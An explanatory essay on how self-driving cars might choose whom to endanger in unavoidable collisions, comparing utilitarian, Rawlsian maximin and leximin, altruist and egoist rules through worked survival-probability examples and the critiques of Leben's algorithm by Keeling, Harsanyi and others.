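# Distributive justice, altruism and egoism as collision rules for self-driving cars

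## What does a car have to decide when a collision cannot be avoided?

A self-driving car has software that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Most of that software exists to prevent collisions, but it cannot prevent all of them. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, or an oncoming driver drifts across the centre line, the car may have too little room to stop but enough to steer. The software then determines who is put at risk, and its programmers wrote it months or years earlier, without knowing who would be on the road.

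Choosing the rule a car's program should follow when a collision is unavoidable is a matter of moral philosophy as much as engineering. Some proposed rules protect whoever would be harmed most. Others give priority to people outside the car, or to the people inside it. All of these are usually compared with the utilitarian rule, which minimizes total harm regardless of who suffers it.

### How the car gets there

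*Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) divides the software of a self-driving car into perception, planning and control. Perception gathers data about the surroundings. Planning, which includes the collision rules, chooses a route, a lane and finally an exact path. Control works out the steering angle and speed that keep the car on that path.

In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) describes how a car's planning software predicts a crash. The software sorts nearby objects into categories such as pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and predicts where each will go, with a degree of confidence. Predictions further into the future are less certain, so the area where an object might be widens into a cone, like the forecast track of a hurricane. Leben uses "danger cone" for the part of that area where two predicted paths run so close together that a reasonable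 driver would shout in alarm. The planner generates many candidate paths and rejects or marks down those that enter a danger cone. His working example, an autonomous wheelchair at the University of Michigan, generates around 400 possible paths through a busy hallway and updates its course up to five times a second. Normally at least one path is clear. Leben defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which every possible action takes the car into another object's danger cone.

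In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one in which the machine will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does next. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, uses this concept to argue that even a flawless car will sometimes crash. He imagines a car waiting at a traffic light, surrounded by other queuing cars, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not get out of the way.

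For the purposes of ethics, an unavoidable collision is a situation in which every manoeuvre open to the car puts at least one person at serious risk. That alone doesn't give the car a decision to make. Geoff Keeling's *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) sets two conditions for the problem: someone must face a risk of harm whatever happens, and there must be a choice about how to allocate the risks between different people. Goodall's boxed-in car has barely any such choice.

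*Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) describes a scene that meets both. A self-driving car is travelling along a single carriageway when an oncoming human driver swerves into its lane. The car brakes but cannot stop in time. It can stay on course and hit the other car head-on, which may be the worst outcome for its own occupant. It can cross into the opposite lane and hit a second oncoming car, whose occupants did nothing to cause the danger. Or it can mount the pavement, where there is a pedestrian.

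Robinson and colleagues point out that simply braking hard and holding the lane is itself a policy and needs a defence like any other, for instance when the lane contains a child and the alternative is a wall. Goodall also notes that at highway speeds, braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone.

Some designs give the software a separate mode for emergencies. *A five-step ethical decision-making model for self-driving vehicles*, by Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, describes a car that first calculates every possible trajectory and its consequences for comfort and safety. If the car cannot keep the risk to everyone within set limits, it enters a "hazard situation mode", in which the software disregards comfort and mobility and compares trajectories by risk alone.

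### One passenger, four pedestrians

A manoeuvre is any action the car can still take, such as braking straight ahead or swerving. A payoff table gives each person's estimated probability of survival under each manoeuvre, and a decision rule uses these estimates to choose one manoeuvre. A single case is enough to compare the main rules. The case comes from a 2017 paper by Leben, and the figures are from John Danaher's summary of that paper, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

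A car is carrying one passenger down a city street when four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car. If the car brakes without swerving, it will not slow down enough and will hit all four. If it swerves, it will hit a solid wall.

| | Brake straight ahead | Swerve into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's probability of survival | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Each pedestrian's probability of survival | 0.05 | 0.99 |
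| Expected number of survivors | 1.19 | 3.97 |

The probabilities are invented, but Danaher supposes that real ones could come from records of past accidents. Leben lists the inputs: the relative speed of the two objects, the angle between them, and the person's size, age and degree of protection. The software would use these to compute a risk of harm between 0 and 1 for each person.

Leben holds that nothing up to this point involves a moral assumption. That is nearly right, though a table of survival probabilities already leaves out severe injuries that people survive, such as brain injuries, and he says he would be willing to revise the scale. The larger moral step is combining several people's risks into a single assessment of a manoeuvre. In his example, a path leads into a cyclist, with a risk of 10 for the passenger and 80 for the cyclist. The path scores 90 if the risks are added,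 80 if only the highest counts, and 10 if only the passenger's counts. The physics is the same in all three cases, but a planner that ranks this path against others may choose differently depending on which score it uses.

### The utilitarian baseline

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences, counting everyone equally. As a collision rule it tells the car to choose the manoeuvre with the least total expected harm, where expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. If death is the only harm in question, this amounts to maximising the expected number of survivors:

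- Brake: 0.99 + (4 × 0.05) = 1.19
- Swerve: 0.01 + (4 × 0.99) = 3.97

The car therefore swerves. The calculation does not assume that the four pedestrians' deaths are independent, and they probably are not, since a car that hits a group is likely to kill several people or none.

Goodall wrote down the general form of the calculation in 2014, as what he called a primitive objective function:

$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

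Here *X* is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x|X)* is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the trajectory. If severity is the number of deaths, braking scores 3.81 and swerving scores 1.03. The car takes the trajectory with the lower score, so it swerves, as before.

The utilitarian car chooses by the number of people and their odds of survival. It gives no weight to where a person is standing, so it does not always favour pedestrians. With one pedestrian instead of four, the expected number of survivors is 1.04 for braking and 1.00 for swerving, so the car brakes and hits the pedestrian. With two pedestrians, the expected number is 1.09 for braking and 1.99 for swerving, so the car swerves.

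Engineers have already coded this idea. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes an algorithm that chooses the collision path with the least severe injuries. It also describes a "deontological" algorithm, based on Immanuel Kant's ethics, that never changes the planned course. In the running example, a car using the second algorithm would continue straight towards the pedestrians.

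In Goodall's view, calculating outcomes and probabilities is the most technically complex part of the formula, but severity (*s*) is the most difficult part morally, because death, injury and property damage must be measured on one scale. If the car measures severity in money, using insurers' damage estimates, it will aim for the cheaper of two vehicles. If it measures likely injury, it will aim for the vehicle with the better safety rating, or for a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. People who paid for protection would then become the preferred targets. The running example avoids this problem by making the potential loss the same for everyone.

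### Justice, altruism and egoism

Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens should be shared among people. In a collision the burden is harm, or the risk of it. A utilitarian total doesn't measure how that burden is shared, so 3.97 expected survivors is the same number whether the remaining danger is spread over five people or falls, as it does here, almost entirely on one. Theories of justice treat that difference as morally important but disagree about what a fair share is. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls and concludes that, when a collision is imminent, expected harm should ideally fall equally on everyone involved. Neither manoeuvre in the example comes close to that. Leben also starts from Rawls but arrives at maximin, the rule of choosing the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off person the highest chance of survival.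 Under maximin the car brakes, because the lowest survival probability is 0.05 if it brakes and 0.01 if it swerves.

Fair sharing also matters in ordinary driving, when no one's life is in immediate danger. Dietrich and Weisswange apply the concept to a semi-autonomous highway driving system in *Distributive justice as an ethical principle for autonomous vehicle behavior beyond hazard scenarios* (2019).

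Altruism is the moral theory that a person ought to act for the good of others, at her own expense if necessary. The altruist rule for cars gives people outside the car priority over its passengers. Under this rule, the car swerves, raising each pedestrian's chance of survival from 0.05 to 0.99.

The word "egoism" covers two claims. Psychological egoism is the claim that people always act in the end out of self-interest, whatever they tell themselves. Ethical egoism is the claim that people ought to do whatever best serves their own interests. Either could be true without the other. When Goodall asks who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the expense of the buyer's own family, he is appealing to motives. If few people would buy one, that would matter a great deal to manufacturers and regulators, but it would not show that passengers ought to come first.

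The egoist rule gives the car's passengers priority over people outside it. A car following this rule brakes, because that leaves the passenger with a 0.99 chance of survival. Danaher calls this kind of program a "Randian algorithm", after Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. The label fits only loosely, because a car has no interests of its own and the rule serves whoever is riding in it. An ethical egoist crossing the street would also have good reason to want other people's cars to follow the altruist rule.

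In this example, the utilitarian and altruist rules make the car swerve, while maximin and the egoist rule make it brake. Each pair agrees only because of the numbers in the example. With a single pedestrian in the road, the utilitarian rule makes the car brake, while the altruist rule still makes it swerve. With four pedestrians and a softer wall that gives the passenger a survival probability of 0.10, maximin makes the car swerve, while the egoist rule still makes it brake.

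### Where the question came from

When Goodall, then a transportation researcher in Virginia, wrote his 2014 paper, he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. No American law on automated vehicles dealt with computer control in the moments before a collision. The laws required a human to be ready to take over, which he thought unrealistic when there might be only a few seconds' warning.

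Goodall proposed developing the ethics of self-driving cars in three phases. In the first, cars would follow explicit rules to minimise overall damage: prefer injury to death, prefer property damage to injury, and protect vulnerable road users first. Developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists would agree on the standards. Where the rules did not distinguish between two similar injuries, the car would use a separate safety metric. Goodall suggested starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine, for example in choosing who receives an organ transplant. If the rules conflicted or did not cover the situation, the car should "brake and evade".

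The second phase would add machine learning. People would score possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real one, and a neural network would learn from the scores. The first-phase rules would still limit what the system could do. In the third phase, the system would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language, because engineers need to trace a fault to correct it. Goodall also wanted openness because a manufacturer has an incentive to favour its own customers, and that preference could stay hidden inside a neural network until someone analysed years of crash data.

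*Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and colleagues, 2023) reviews 101 relevant publications from 2014 to July 2023, slightly more of them from engineering and transportation than from philosophy. The text of the review is also part of Poszler's dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024). The reviewed publications apply several theories to the car's decisions, namely deontology (follow certain rules or duties), virtue ethics, consequentialism (including utilitarianism), contractualism (follow principles people would agree to) and risk ethics (balance and limit risks). Another strand, descriptive ethics, draws on what people say they prefer.

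Far fewer publications included a computation. Poszler lists 14 that computed a utilitarian approach, 12 for deontology, 11 for risk ethics, six for contractualism, four for descriptive ethics and one for virtue ethics. Maximin and leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person, appear under contractualism. Altruism and egoism are not listed separately. Self-preservation appears as a preference of survey respondents, not as a theory that anyone defended.

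## How does Rawls's theory of justice become a collision rule?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked how the main institutions of a society should share out rights, opportunities and wealth among people who want different things from life. His answer relies on an imagined negotiation. Leben's collision rule applies much the same negotiation to a single crash.

### The original position

People who negotiate over the rules of their society usually know what they stand to gain, so the rich argue against redistribution and the poor argue for it. Rawls therefore imagined negotiators who do not know who they are. He called this situation the original position, and the limit on their knowledge the veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the negotiators do not know their own personal characteristics, their idea of a good life, or the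 history and circumstances of their society. They still know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences. They are given a list of the main theories of justice and have to choose the one that will serve them best.

These negotiators can be entirely selfish, because none of them knows which terms would favour her. Leben gives the example of a proposal to enslave all Norwegians, which nobody behind the veil would accept because anyone there might turn out to be Norwegian.

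Rawls held that the negotiators would choose as if by maximin, judging each option by the worst position it might put them in. He did not think this very pessimistic rule was a sensible way to choose in general. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, explains that Rawls used it as a "heuristic device", and lists three features of the original position that lead people to choose this way. The negotiators have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular position, they care much more about securing certain basic interests than about further gains, and some of the options would leave those interests unprotected.

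A crash shares only some of these features. The outcome could be terrible, but caution doesn't make anyone safe, because the best minimum in the case of the four pedestrians is a 0.05 chance of survival. Another mismatch is that a person behind the veil could calculate her odds. The payoff table has five people in it, so she would have a one in five chance of being the passenger and a four in five chance of being a pedestrian.

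Leben deals with the odds by making the veil of ignorance thicker, so that his negotiators know what happens to a person in each position but not how many people occupy it. He reasons that the veil is meant to make everyone's interests identical, and a person who knew she had only a 2 per cent chance of being paralysed would have less reason to care about paralysed people than someone with no idea of her chances. Without this restriction, Leben concedes, the negotiators would choose by expected value, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, and end up with a form of utilitarianism.

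The negotiators also need to divide what Rawls called "primary goods", the things that people need whatever else they want. Leben lists these as life, health, opportunity and essential resources. He takes health to be the one at stake in a crash and measures it by the probability of survival.

### The procedure

Leben proposed the rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), where he took over Rawls's assumption about maximin and turned it into something a program could run. Danaher's summary, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars*, describes the procedure, which comes to five steps:

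1. List everyone at risk, every manoeuvre the car can still make, and each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. For each manoeuvre, find the lowest of these probabilities.
3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If two or more manoeuvres tie, mask the tied value, so that the program ignores it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the values that remain.
5. If the manoeuvres are still tied when there is nothing left to compare, choose one of them at random.

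Steps 2 and 3 are maximin. Danaher credits Leben with the masking and the random choice. He is right about the random choice, but Rawls did describe a tie-break for social institutions. If two arrangements are equally good for the worst-off group, Rawls compares them by how well the second worst-off group does, and so on upwards. Leben departs further from Rawls in step 1. Rawls's negotiators choose principles of justice for distributing rights and income across a whole society, whereas Leben's divide up chances of survival by choosing what one car should do in the next second.

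Leben allows the program to use physical facts about the people on its list that affect their survival, but not their race, religion or occupation. Animals have moral standing in his theory, but their welfare affects the program's choice only when no human stands to lose life, health, opportunity or essential resources.

In the running example, the procedure ends at step 3 and the car brakes, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. Each pedestrian then has a 95 per cent chance of dying, and the chance that all four die is between 80 and 95 per cent, depending on how strongly their outcomes are correlated.

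The number of pedestrians doesn't affect the choice. If there were forty in the road instead of four, each with the same 0.05 chance of survival, the car would still brake. The choice depends only on which of the two low survival chances is smaller, and Danaher points out that swapping them reverses the choice. If each pedestrian had a 0.01 chance when the car brakes, and the passenger had a 0.05 chance when it swerves, the car would swerve. The table compares this case with the original and with a third in which both low chances are 0.05.

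| | Lowest value, brake | Lowest value, swerve | Maximin | Expected survivors, brake | Expected survivors, swerve | Utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.05 | 0.01 | Brake | 1.19 | 3.97 | Swerve |
| Low values exchanged | 0.01 | 0.05 | Swerve | 1.03 | 4.01 | Swerve |
| Low values equal | 0.05 | 0.05 | Tie | 1.19 | 4.01 | Swerve |

A shift of four percentage points between the first and second rows changes whether one person or four will probably die, though the utilitarian totals barely change. Estimates based on old accident records are unlikely to be accurate to within four points.

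### Breaking ties

Another case shows how the tie-break works. A car with one passenger can either brake and hit a cyclist, with some danger to a nearby pedestrian, or swerve and hit the pedestrian, with more danger to the passenger.

| Probability of survival | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cyclist | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The lowest value in both columns is 0.20. Once the program masks it, the lowest remaining value is 0.60 for braking and 0.70 for swerving, so the car swerves. A utilitarian car would brake, because braking gives 1.75 expected survivors and swerving gives 1.70.

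Here each column contains the tied value only once. If a column contains it several times, the program could mask every copy or just one, and that choice can determine who dies. In the third row of the earlier table, the wall is exactly as dangerous to the passenger as the car is to the pedestrians. Leben masked every copy in his original paper. That leaves 0.99 for the passenger if the car brakes and 0.99 for each pedestrian if it swerves, which is another tie, so the car in effect chooses at random between probably killing one person and probably killing four.

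In his 2019 book, *Ethics for Robots*, Leben calls this version "Maximin+" and replaces it with leximin, which removes only one copy of the lowest value from each option at a time. Removing one 0.05 from each column still leaves three pedestrians with a 0.05 chance of survival if the car brakes, while everyone left in the swerving column has a 0.99 chance, so the car swerves.

Leben changed his mind because Maximin+ can miss a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In his example, the second person does better under the distribution (1, 2, 2) than under (1, 1, 2), and the other two do equally well under both. But if the program masks all the 1s and then all the 2s, it has no values left to compare.

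Leximin avoids this mistake because it always ranks a Pareto improvement above the original distribution. When the values in each distribution are listed from lowest to highest, each value in the improved distribution is at least as high as the one in the same position in the original, and at least one is higher. Leximin compares the lists from the lowest value up and ranks the distributions by the first difference, which must favour the improved one.

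The revision lets the number of people count, but only when their losses are equal in size. Exact ties between decimals are rare, so much would depend on how finely the car measures. A program that treated survival chances within five percentage points as equal would treat 0.05 and 0.01 as tied. Under leximin the car would then swerve, and the four pedestrians in the original example would probably live. Choosing that margin would therefore be a moral decision, though the engineer might not notice.

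In the book, Leben also measures each outcome as a change from the person's situation beforehand. This makes no difference in the running example, where everyone starts at 0.99. The worst loss is 0.94 if the car brakes and 0.98 if it swerves, so it still brakes. The measure could matter if someone was already in danger. For example, an injured man lying in the road might have a 0.50 chance of survival. Braking would hit him and reduce his chance to 0.10, while swerving would reduce the passenger's chance from 0.99 to 0.20. The car should swerve if it compares final chances, because 0.20 is better than 0.10, but it should brake if it compares losses, because the injured man would lose 0.40 and the passenger 0.79. Leben's preferred measure can therefore disadvantage the person who was worst off to begin with.

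### Steering by the worst-off person

Leben also describes how the rule could influence a car's steering before a collision becomes unavoidable. He compares the planner's map to a rubber sheet with a marble rolling across it. The destination pulls the sheet down and each obstacle pushes it up, so the marble rolls towards the goal and curves around whatever is in the way. The height of each bump depends on the risk to the worst-off person if the car hits that obstacle. A strong enough pull from the destination could overcome the push from an obstacle. Leben accepts this because he thinks acting immorally is occasionally in an agent's own interest.

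He expects the choice of rule to affect mainly small adjustments of angle and speed, repeated over millions of encounters. He predicts that a utilitarian program would have fewer collisions overall and that a Rawlsian one might have fewer fatal collisions. He proposes a large simulation as the best test. Fewer fatal collisions would not necessarily mean fewer deaths, since one collision can kill several people.

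### Why maximin?

In his 2017 paper, Leben took maximin from Rawls as an assumption. In *Ethics for Robots*, he defends it with a theory of what morality is for. He thinks human moral judgement evolved to solve the problem of getting self-interested creatures to cooperate, and that engineers should work on that problem directly instead of imitating human psychology.

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police offer two prisoners the same deal. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the partner serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves two. Whatever the partner does, a prisoner gets a shorter sentence by informing. So two self-interested prisoners both inform and serve five years each, when they could have served two by staying silent. Leben judges a moral theory by whether people who follow it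 avoid outcomes like this one.

Utilitarianism recommends cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a variant that Leben calls the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma. In the variant, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only the first player cooperates, she gets 0 and the second gets 1,000. If only the second cooperates, he gets 0 and the first gets 3. Utilitarianism favors letting the second player exploit the first, because that produces the highest total. Maximin chooses the outcome with the highest minimum payoff. The minimum is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when neither does and 0 otherwise, so maximin recommends cooperation. Libertarianism, as Leben defines it, forbids violating anyone's rights but doesn't require helping anyone. It recommends cooperation in both versions of the dilemma, but fails to do so in games where players can refuse to cooperate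 without taking anything from each other.

This is a fair argument for maximin where everyone can gain by cooperating, but it is less clear what it proves about a crash. In the running example, neither manoeuvre is better for everyone, so there is no cooperative outcome to choose. Leben treats such cases as dilemmas and applies the rule that did best in the games to them too. Someone could agree that maximin protects well against exploitation and still doubt that it is the right rule for an emergency in which nobody is exploiting anybody.

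### Age, helmets and intuition

Leben answers three objections to using the rule in cars. One is that survival probability doesn't reflect how long a person has left to live, or in what state of health. He replied in 2017 that the program could include this. Health services already compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life but give less weight to those spent in poor health. The car would need everyone's score before the crash, and Danaher notes that people might have to carry devices to transmit it, which would be a considerable burden on society.

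Leben is warier in the book. He still thinks people behind the veil might favour whoever has more good years left, but he calls this "skating on thin ice" for a follower of Rawls, because it comes close to ranking people by their social value. He has since written a chapter called *Discrimination in Algorithmic Trolley Problems* (2022).

Weighting survival chances by life years could also produce the opposite of what its supporters want. Suppose the car must hit either a young woman with 30 good years left or an old man with five, and that whoever it hits has a 0.10 chance of survival while the other has 0.99. If it hits the woman, she has 3 expected years and the man has 4.95. If it hits the man, he has 0.5 and she has 29.7. A car following maximin would hit the woman, because the worst-off person would then have 3 expected years rather than 0.5. Supporters of the weighting would get their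 result only by using Leben's other revision and comparing losses. The woman stands to lose 26.7 expected years and the man 4.45, so the car would hit the man.

Another objection is that maximin rewards people for protecting themselves less. In the running example, the car avoids the wall because hitting it would be slightly deadlier for the passenger than being hit by the car would be for the pedestrians. Goodall had the same worry about helmets and crash-minimising cars. If the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet, which raises the chance of survival from 0.20 to 0.30, maximin sends the car towards the rider with the helmet.

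Leben separates the practical side of this complaint from the moral one. On the practical side, he says, nobody has a good reason to leave a helmet at home. Dilemmas of this kind are extremely rare and ordinary crashes are not, so a helmet is far more likely to save its owner than to make a self-driving car steer toward them. He compares the risk to that of a seat belt, which very occasionally injures the person wearing it. This reply is convincing, at least while the dilemmas stay rare.

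Leben objects on moral grounds to the words "punish" and "target", because the program is designed only to raise the lowest chance of survival, not to hurt anyone. He adds that if people would choose leximin from the original position, its results are fair by definition. But the careful rider's complaint is that she bears a risk because she was careful, whether or not anyone meant her harm. The appeal to the original position is also inconclusive, because negotiators behind the veil know how incentives work and might prefer a version of the rule that ignores helmets. Leben already allows the program to use average values for age and size when it lacks better data. It could also use an average value for motorcyclists' protection, though this would make its estimate less accurate.

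The last objection is that a car that drives into four people to spare one has done the wrong thing. Leben replies that any moral rule will give some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is probably true, but it applies equally to the utilitarian rule, so it gives no reason to prefer maximin. He also replies that the result looks less strange from behind a thick veil, to someone who has no idea which person she will turn out to be. This helps only if the veil also hides how many people are standing in the road. If she knew there were four pedestrians and one passenger, self-interest alone would lead her to want the car to swerve.

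## Is it just to protect the worst-off person when more people die?

In the case of the four pedestrians, Leben's rule makes four deaths likely in order to raise the lowest chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.05. Geoff Keeling argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that there is reason to reject the rule. Part of his case concerns what a rational person would choose behind the veil of ignorance, a point on which Harsanyi had already challenged Rawls.

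### An equal chance of being anyone

Suppose a woman is about to become one of the five people in the example and has an equal chance of being any of them. Her overall chance of survival is:

- Brake: (0.99 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.238
- Swerve: (0.01 + 4 × 0.99) / 5 = 0.794

If she cares only about herself, she will want the car to swerve. The two figures are the utilitarian totals divided by five. If only survival matters and the same people are at risk either way, the manoeuvre with the most expected survivors also gives a randomly placed person the best chance of surviving. Harsanyi used this kind of imagined choice in the 1950s, before Rawls published his own version.

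Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, challenges the idea that people behind the veil would choose by maximin by applying the rule to an everyday decision. Someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that would require a flight. The worst possible outcome of the trip is a fatal crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely the crash and however much she wants the other job. Harsanyi adds that a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

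He thinks the rule's underlying mistake is that it violates continuity, because it lets a possible disaster decide the choice however improbable that disaster is. Keeling's argument uses a closely related axiom of expected utility theory, the Archimedean property. Under this property, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then for some positive probability ε, perhaps tiny, she would rather take a gamble that gives her A with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε than have B for certain. Here A is the Chicago job, B is the New York job and C is death. Most people who board planes seem to accept such a gamble.

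This is a good objection to maximin as a rule for running one's life, but it doesn't apply directly to Leben's program. The program compares probabilities of survival, so it distinguishes a one-in-a-million risk of death from certain death. But the objection applies to the argument behind the program, in which negotiators consider only the worst position they might occupy and ignore how likely they are to occupy it.

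A follower of Rawls can reply that nobody behind the veil has grounds for treating the positions as equally likely. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman similarly argues against the philosopher Lara Buchak that the assumption of equal chances is untenable. Buchak takes a position between Harsanyi and Rawls, in which people behind the veil consider the odds but are averse to risk.

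That claim is reasonable for a whole society, when the negotiators don't know its history or circumstances. It is harder to defend for a crash, because the program has a list of five people, and someone who knows only that she is on the list has no reason to think she is more likely to be one of them than another.

Leben avoids the calculation by hiding the number of people in each position, and this affects the result more than maximin does. A negotiator who knows only that there are passengers and pedestrians, and who treats the two positions as equally likely, has a 0.52 chance of survival if the car brakes and 0.50 if it swerves. She would choose braking even if she weren't pessimistic. Once she knows there are four pedestrians, her chance is 0.238 if the car brakes and 0.794 if it swerves. If she cares only about survival, she will then choose swerving, however cautious she is. A cautious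 person may give up a higher average payoff for a safer one, but here the possible outcomes are life and death either way, so the safer choice is the one with the higher chance of survival.

Leben hides the number of pedestrians on the grounds that the veil should make everyone's interests identical. But hiding each person's own position already does that, because knowing the number doesn't tell anyone which terms would favour her. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, finds it hard to see why anyone should adopt a version of the original position with extra stipulations over one without them.

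Daskal thinks the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls comes down to continuity, and that a Rawlsian does best to reject it. Rejecting it means holding that there is a threshold in what people value, and that no gain above it is worth any risk of falling below it. Daskal doubts that this saves the difference principle, Rawls's rule that institutions should be judged by how the least advantaged fare under them, though he allows that it may support part of Rawls's view of basic liberties. It also doesn't support braking, because if any good lies at such a threshold, survival does, and a person who puts survival before everything else will want the best available chance of it.

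### What is the rule sharing out?

Keeling raises another objection, which he credits to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Rawls's negotiators divide primary goods, and survival may well be one, but it is not obvious that a *probability* of survival is. Leben's negotiators are choosing between gambles on a primary good.

This leaves Leben with two ways to describe the good at stake, and neither clearly supports braking. If the good is survival itself, a negotiator wants to survive, and she can use Harsanyi's figures to see how likely that is. If the good is the chance of survival, and justice requires distributing it for the benefit of whoever has least, the car could also draw lots, an option missing from the payoff table. A lottery distributes chances much better than braking does.

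Keeling also points out that leximin, given complete information about who will survive, saves the greater number when the choice is between one person and many. The running example shows why this is odd. If every survival chance is rounded to 0 or 1, braking certainly kills the four pedestrians and swerving certainly kills the passenger. The lowest value is then 0 under both manoeuvres, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of swerving. With the original figures, where the car is only nearly certain of the outcomes, leximin favours braking.

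Better sensors could therefore reverse the decision without any real change in the danger. This seems more damaging than the dispute about rational choice, because a person can accept Leben's account of fairness and still find it strange that four lives should depend on whether the car is certain or almost certain. Treating 0.05 and 0.01 as tied would remove the reversal in this case, but it would also let the number of lives decide whenever the worst chances are close, which concedes a good deal to the critics.

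### A society and a single crash

Harsanyi's medical example is closer to a collision than his example about jobs. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is the less fortunate of the two, while common sense gives it to the patient who would recover. (Leben's later version of his rule, which compares losses, would probably side with common sense here, since the healthy patient has far more to lose.)

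Harsanyi reports that Rawls accepted such implications on Kantian grounds. On this view, passing over the worse-off person because someone else would benefit more treats the worse-off person merely as a means. Harsanyi finds this interpretation forced. The doctor who withholds a drug from a patient with no prior right to it isn't using that patient for anything. If passing someone over did count as using them, giving absolute priority to one person's trivial need would count as using everyone else.

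Kant's principle against using people merely as means gives little support to either side in the running example. If the car brakes, it doesn't use the pedestrians' bodies to save the passenger, who would be just as safe if the road were empty. If it swerves, the pedestrians survive because the car is no longer heading toward them, not because the passenger dies.

Rawls answered examples about doctors more simply, by saying that maximin was meant for the large institutions of a society and not for small-scale decisions such as how to treat a patient. This defends his theory, but it counts against a program that applies maximin to a single crash.

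Leben could respond that a collision rule installed in millions of cars is itself an institution. That is plausible, but it changes who counts as worst off. Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over a whole life under a set of rules, so the relevant comparison would be between lives lived under different collision rules rather than positions in one crash. In a town where all such crashes are like the running example and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the five positions, a resident involved in a crash has a 0.238 chance of surviving if the cars brake and a 0.794 chance if they swerve. Swerving gives everyone better prospects, including the least advantaged, so applying maximin to the choice of rule would mean rejecting maximin as the rule for the car.

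In real towns, some people ride more than others. Someone who rides almost everywhere would be safer if cars braked, while someone who can't afford to ride would be safer still if cars swerved. A Rawlsian would presumably give more weight to the person who can't afford to ride, because people without access to a car are generally poorer. But that argument depends on social disadvantage, not on whether hitting the wall is four percentage points deadlier than being hit by the car.

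Some work applying Rawls to self-driving cars does consider only institutions. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Basic Structure of Society* (2022) uses the original position to consider the millions of drivers who could quickly lose their jobs to self-driving trucks and taxis, and distinguishes this from dilemmas on the road. In medicine, Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, argues that a credibly Rawlsian theory would put the fairness of the allocation procedure first and would not directly specify how much each person should get. If the same is true of collisions, Rawls's theory may be more useful for deciding how a country should choose its rule than for deciding what the rule should be.

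### Complaints that don't add up

The case for protecting the worst-off person does not have to rely on the veil of ignorance. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, justifies the difference principle to each person separately. His justification gives moral weight to whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been, which he thinks both Rawls and the utilitarians ignore.

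Otsuka discusses the difference principle, not cars, but similar reasoning defends Leben's rule better than the veil does. If the car brakes, each pedestrian can complain that swerving would have raised her chance of survival by 0.94. If it swerves, the passenger can complain that braking would have raised his by 0.98. No pedestrian's complaint is as large as the passenger's, and nobody experiences the sum of the pedestrians' complaints. So if we can only compare one person's complaint with another's, the car should brake.

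The weak point is that the two figures, 0.98 and 0.94, are so close. A driver could not justify much to four bereaved families by pointing to that difference. It would be more natural to say that all five people have about as much at stake, and then to break the tie by saving the larger group or by tossing a coin. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a rescuer should save the larger group, even though his theory compares individuals' reasons without adding them together.

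### Taurek's coin

In a 1977 article, "Should the Numbers Count?", John Taurek argued for flipping a coin when a rescuer can save either one stranger or a group of five. Most people think it would be worse if the five died. Taurek accepted that it would be worse for each of the five and better for the one, but he denied that it would be worse overall, apart from how it affects each person. Reich (2022), in *Is Saving More Lives Always Better*, points out that five pens are worth more to her than one because their value adds up for her, the person who will use them. Taurek thought that adding up people's deaths in this way treated people like objects.

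He would therefore flip a coin, which gives all six strangers a 50 per cent chance. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, calls the underlying principle "Equal Greatest Chance". Under this principle, the rescuer must give everyone the same chance of survival and make that chance as high as possible.

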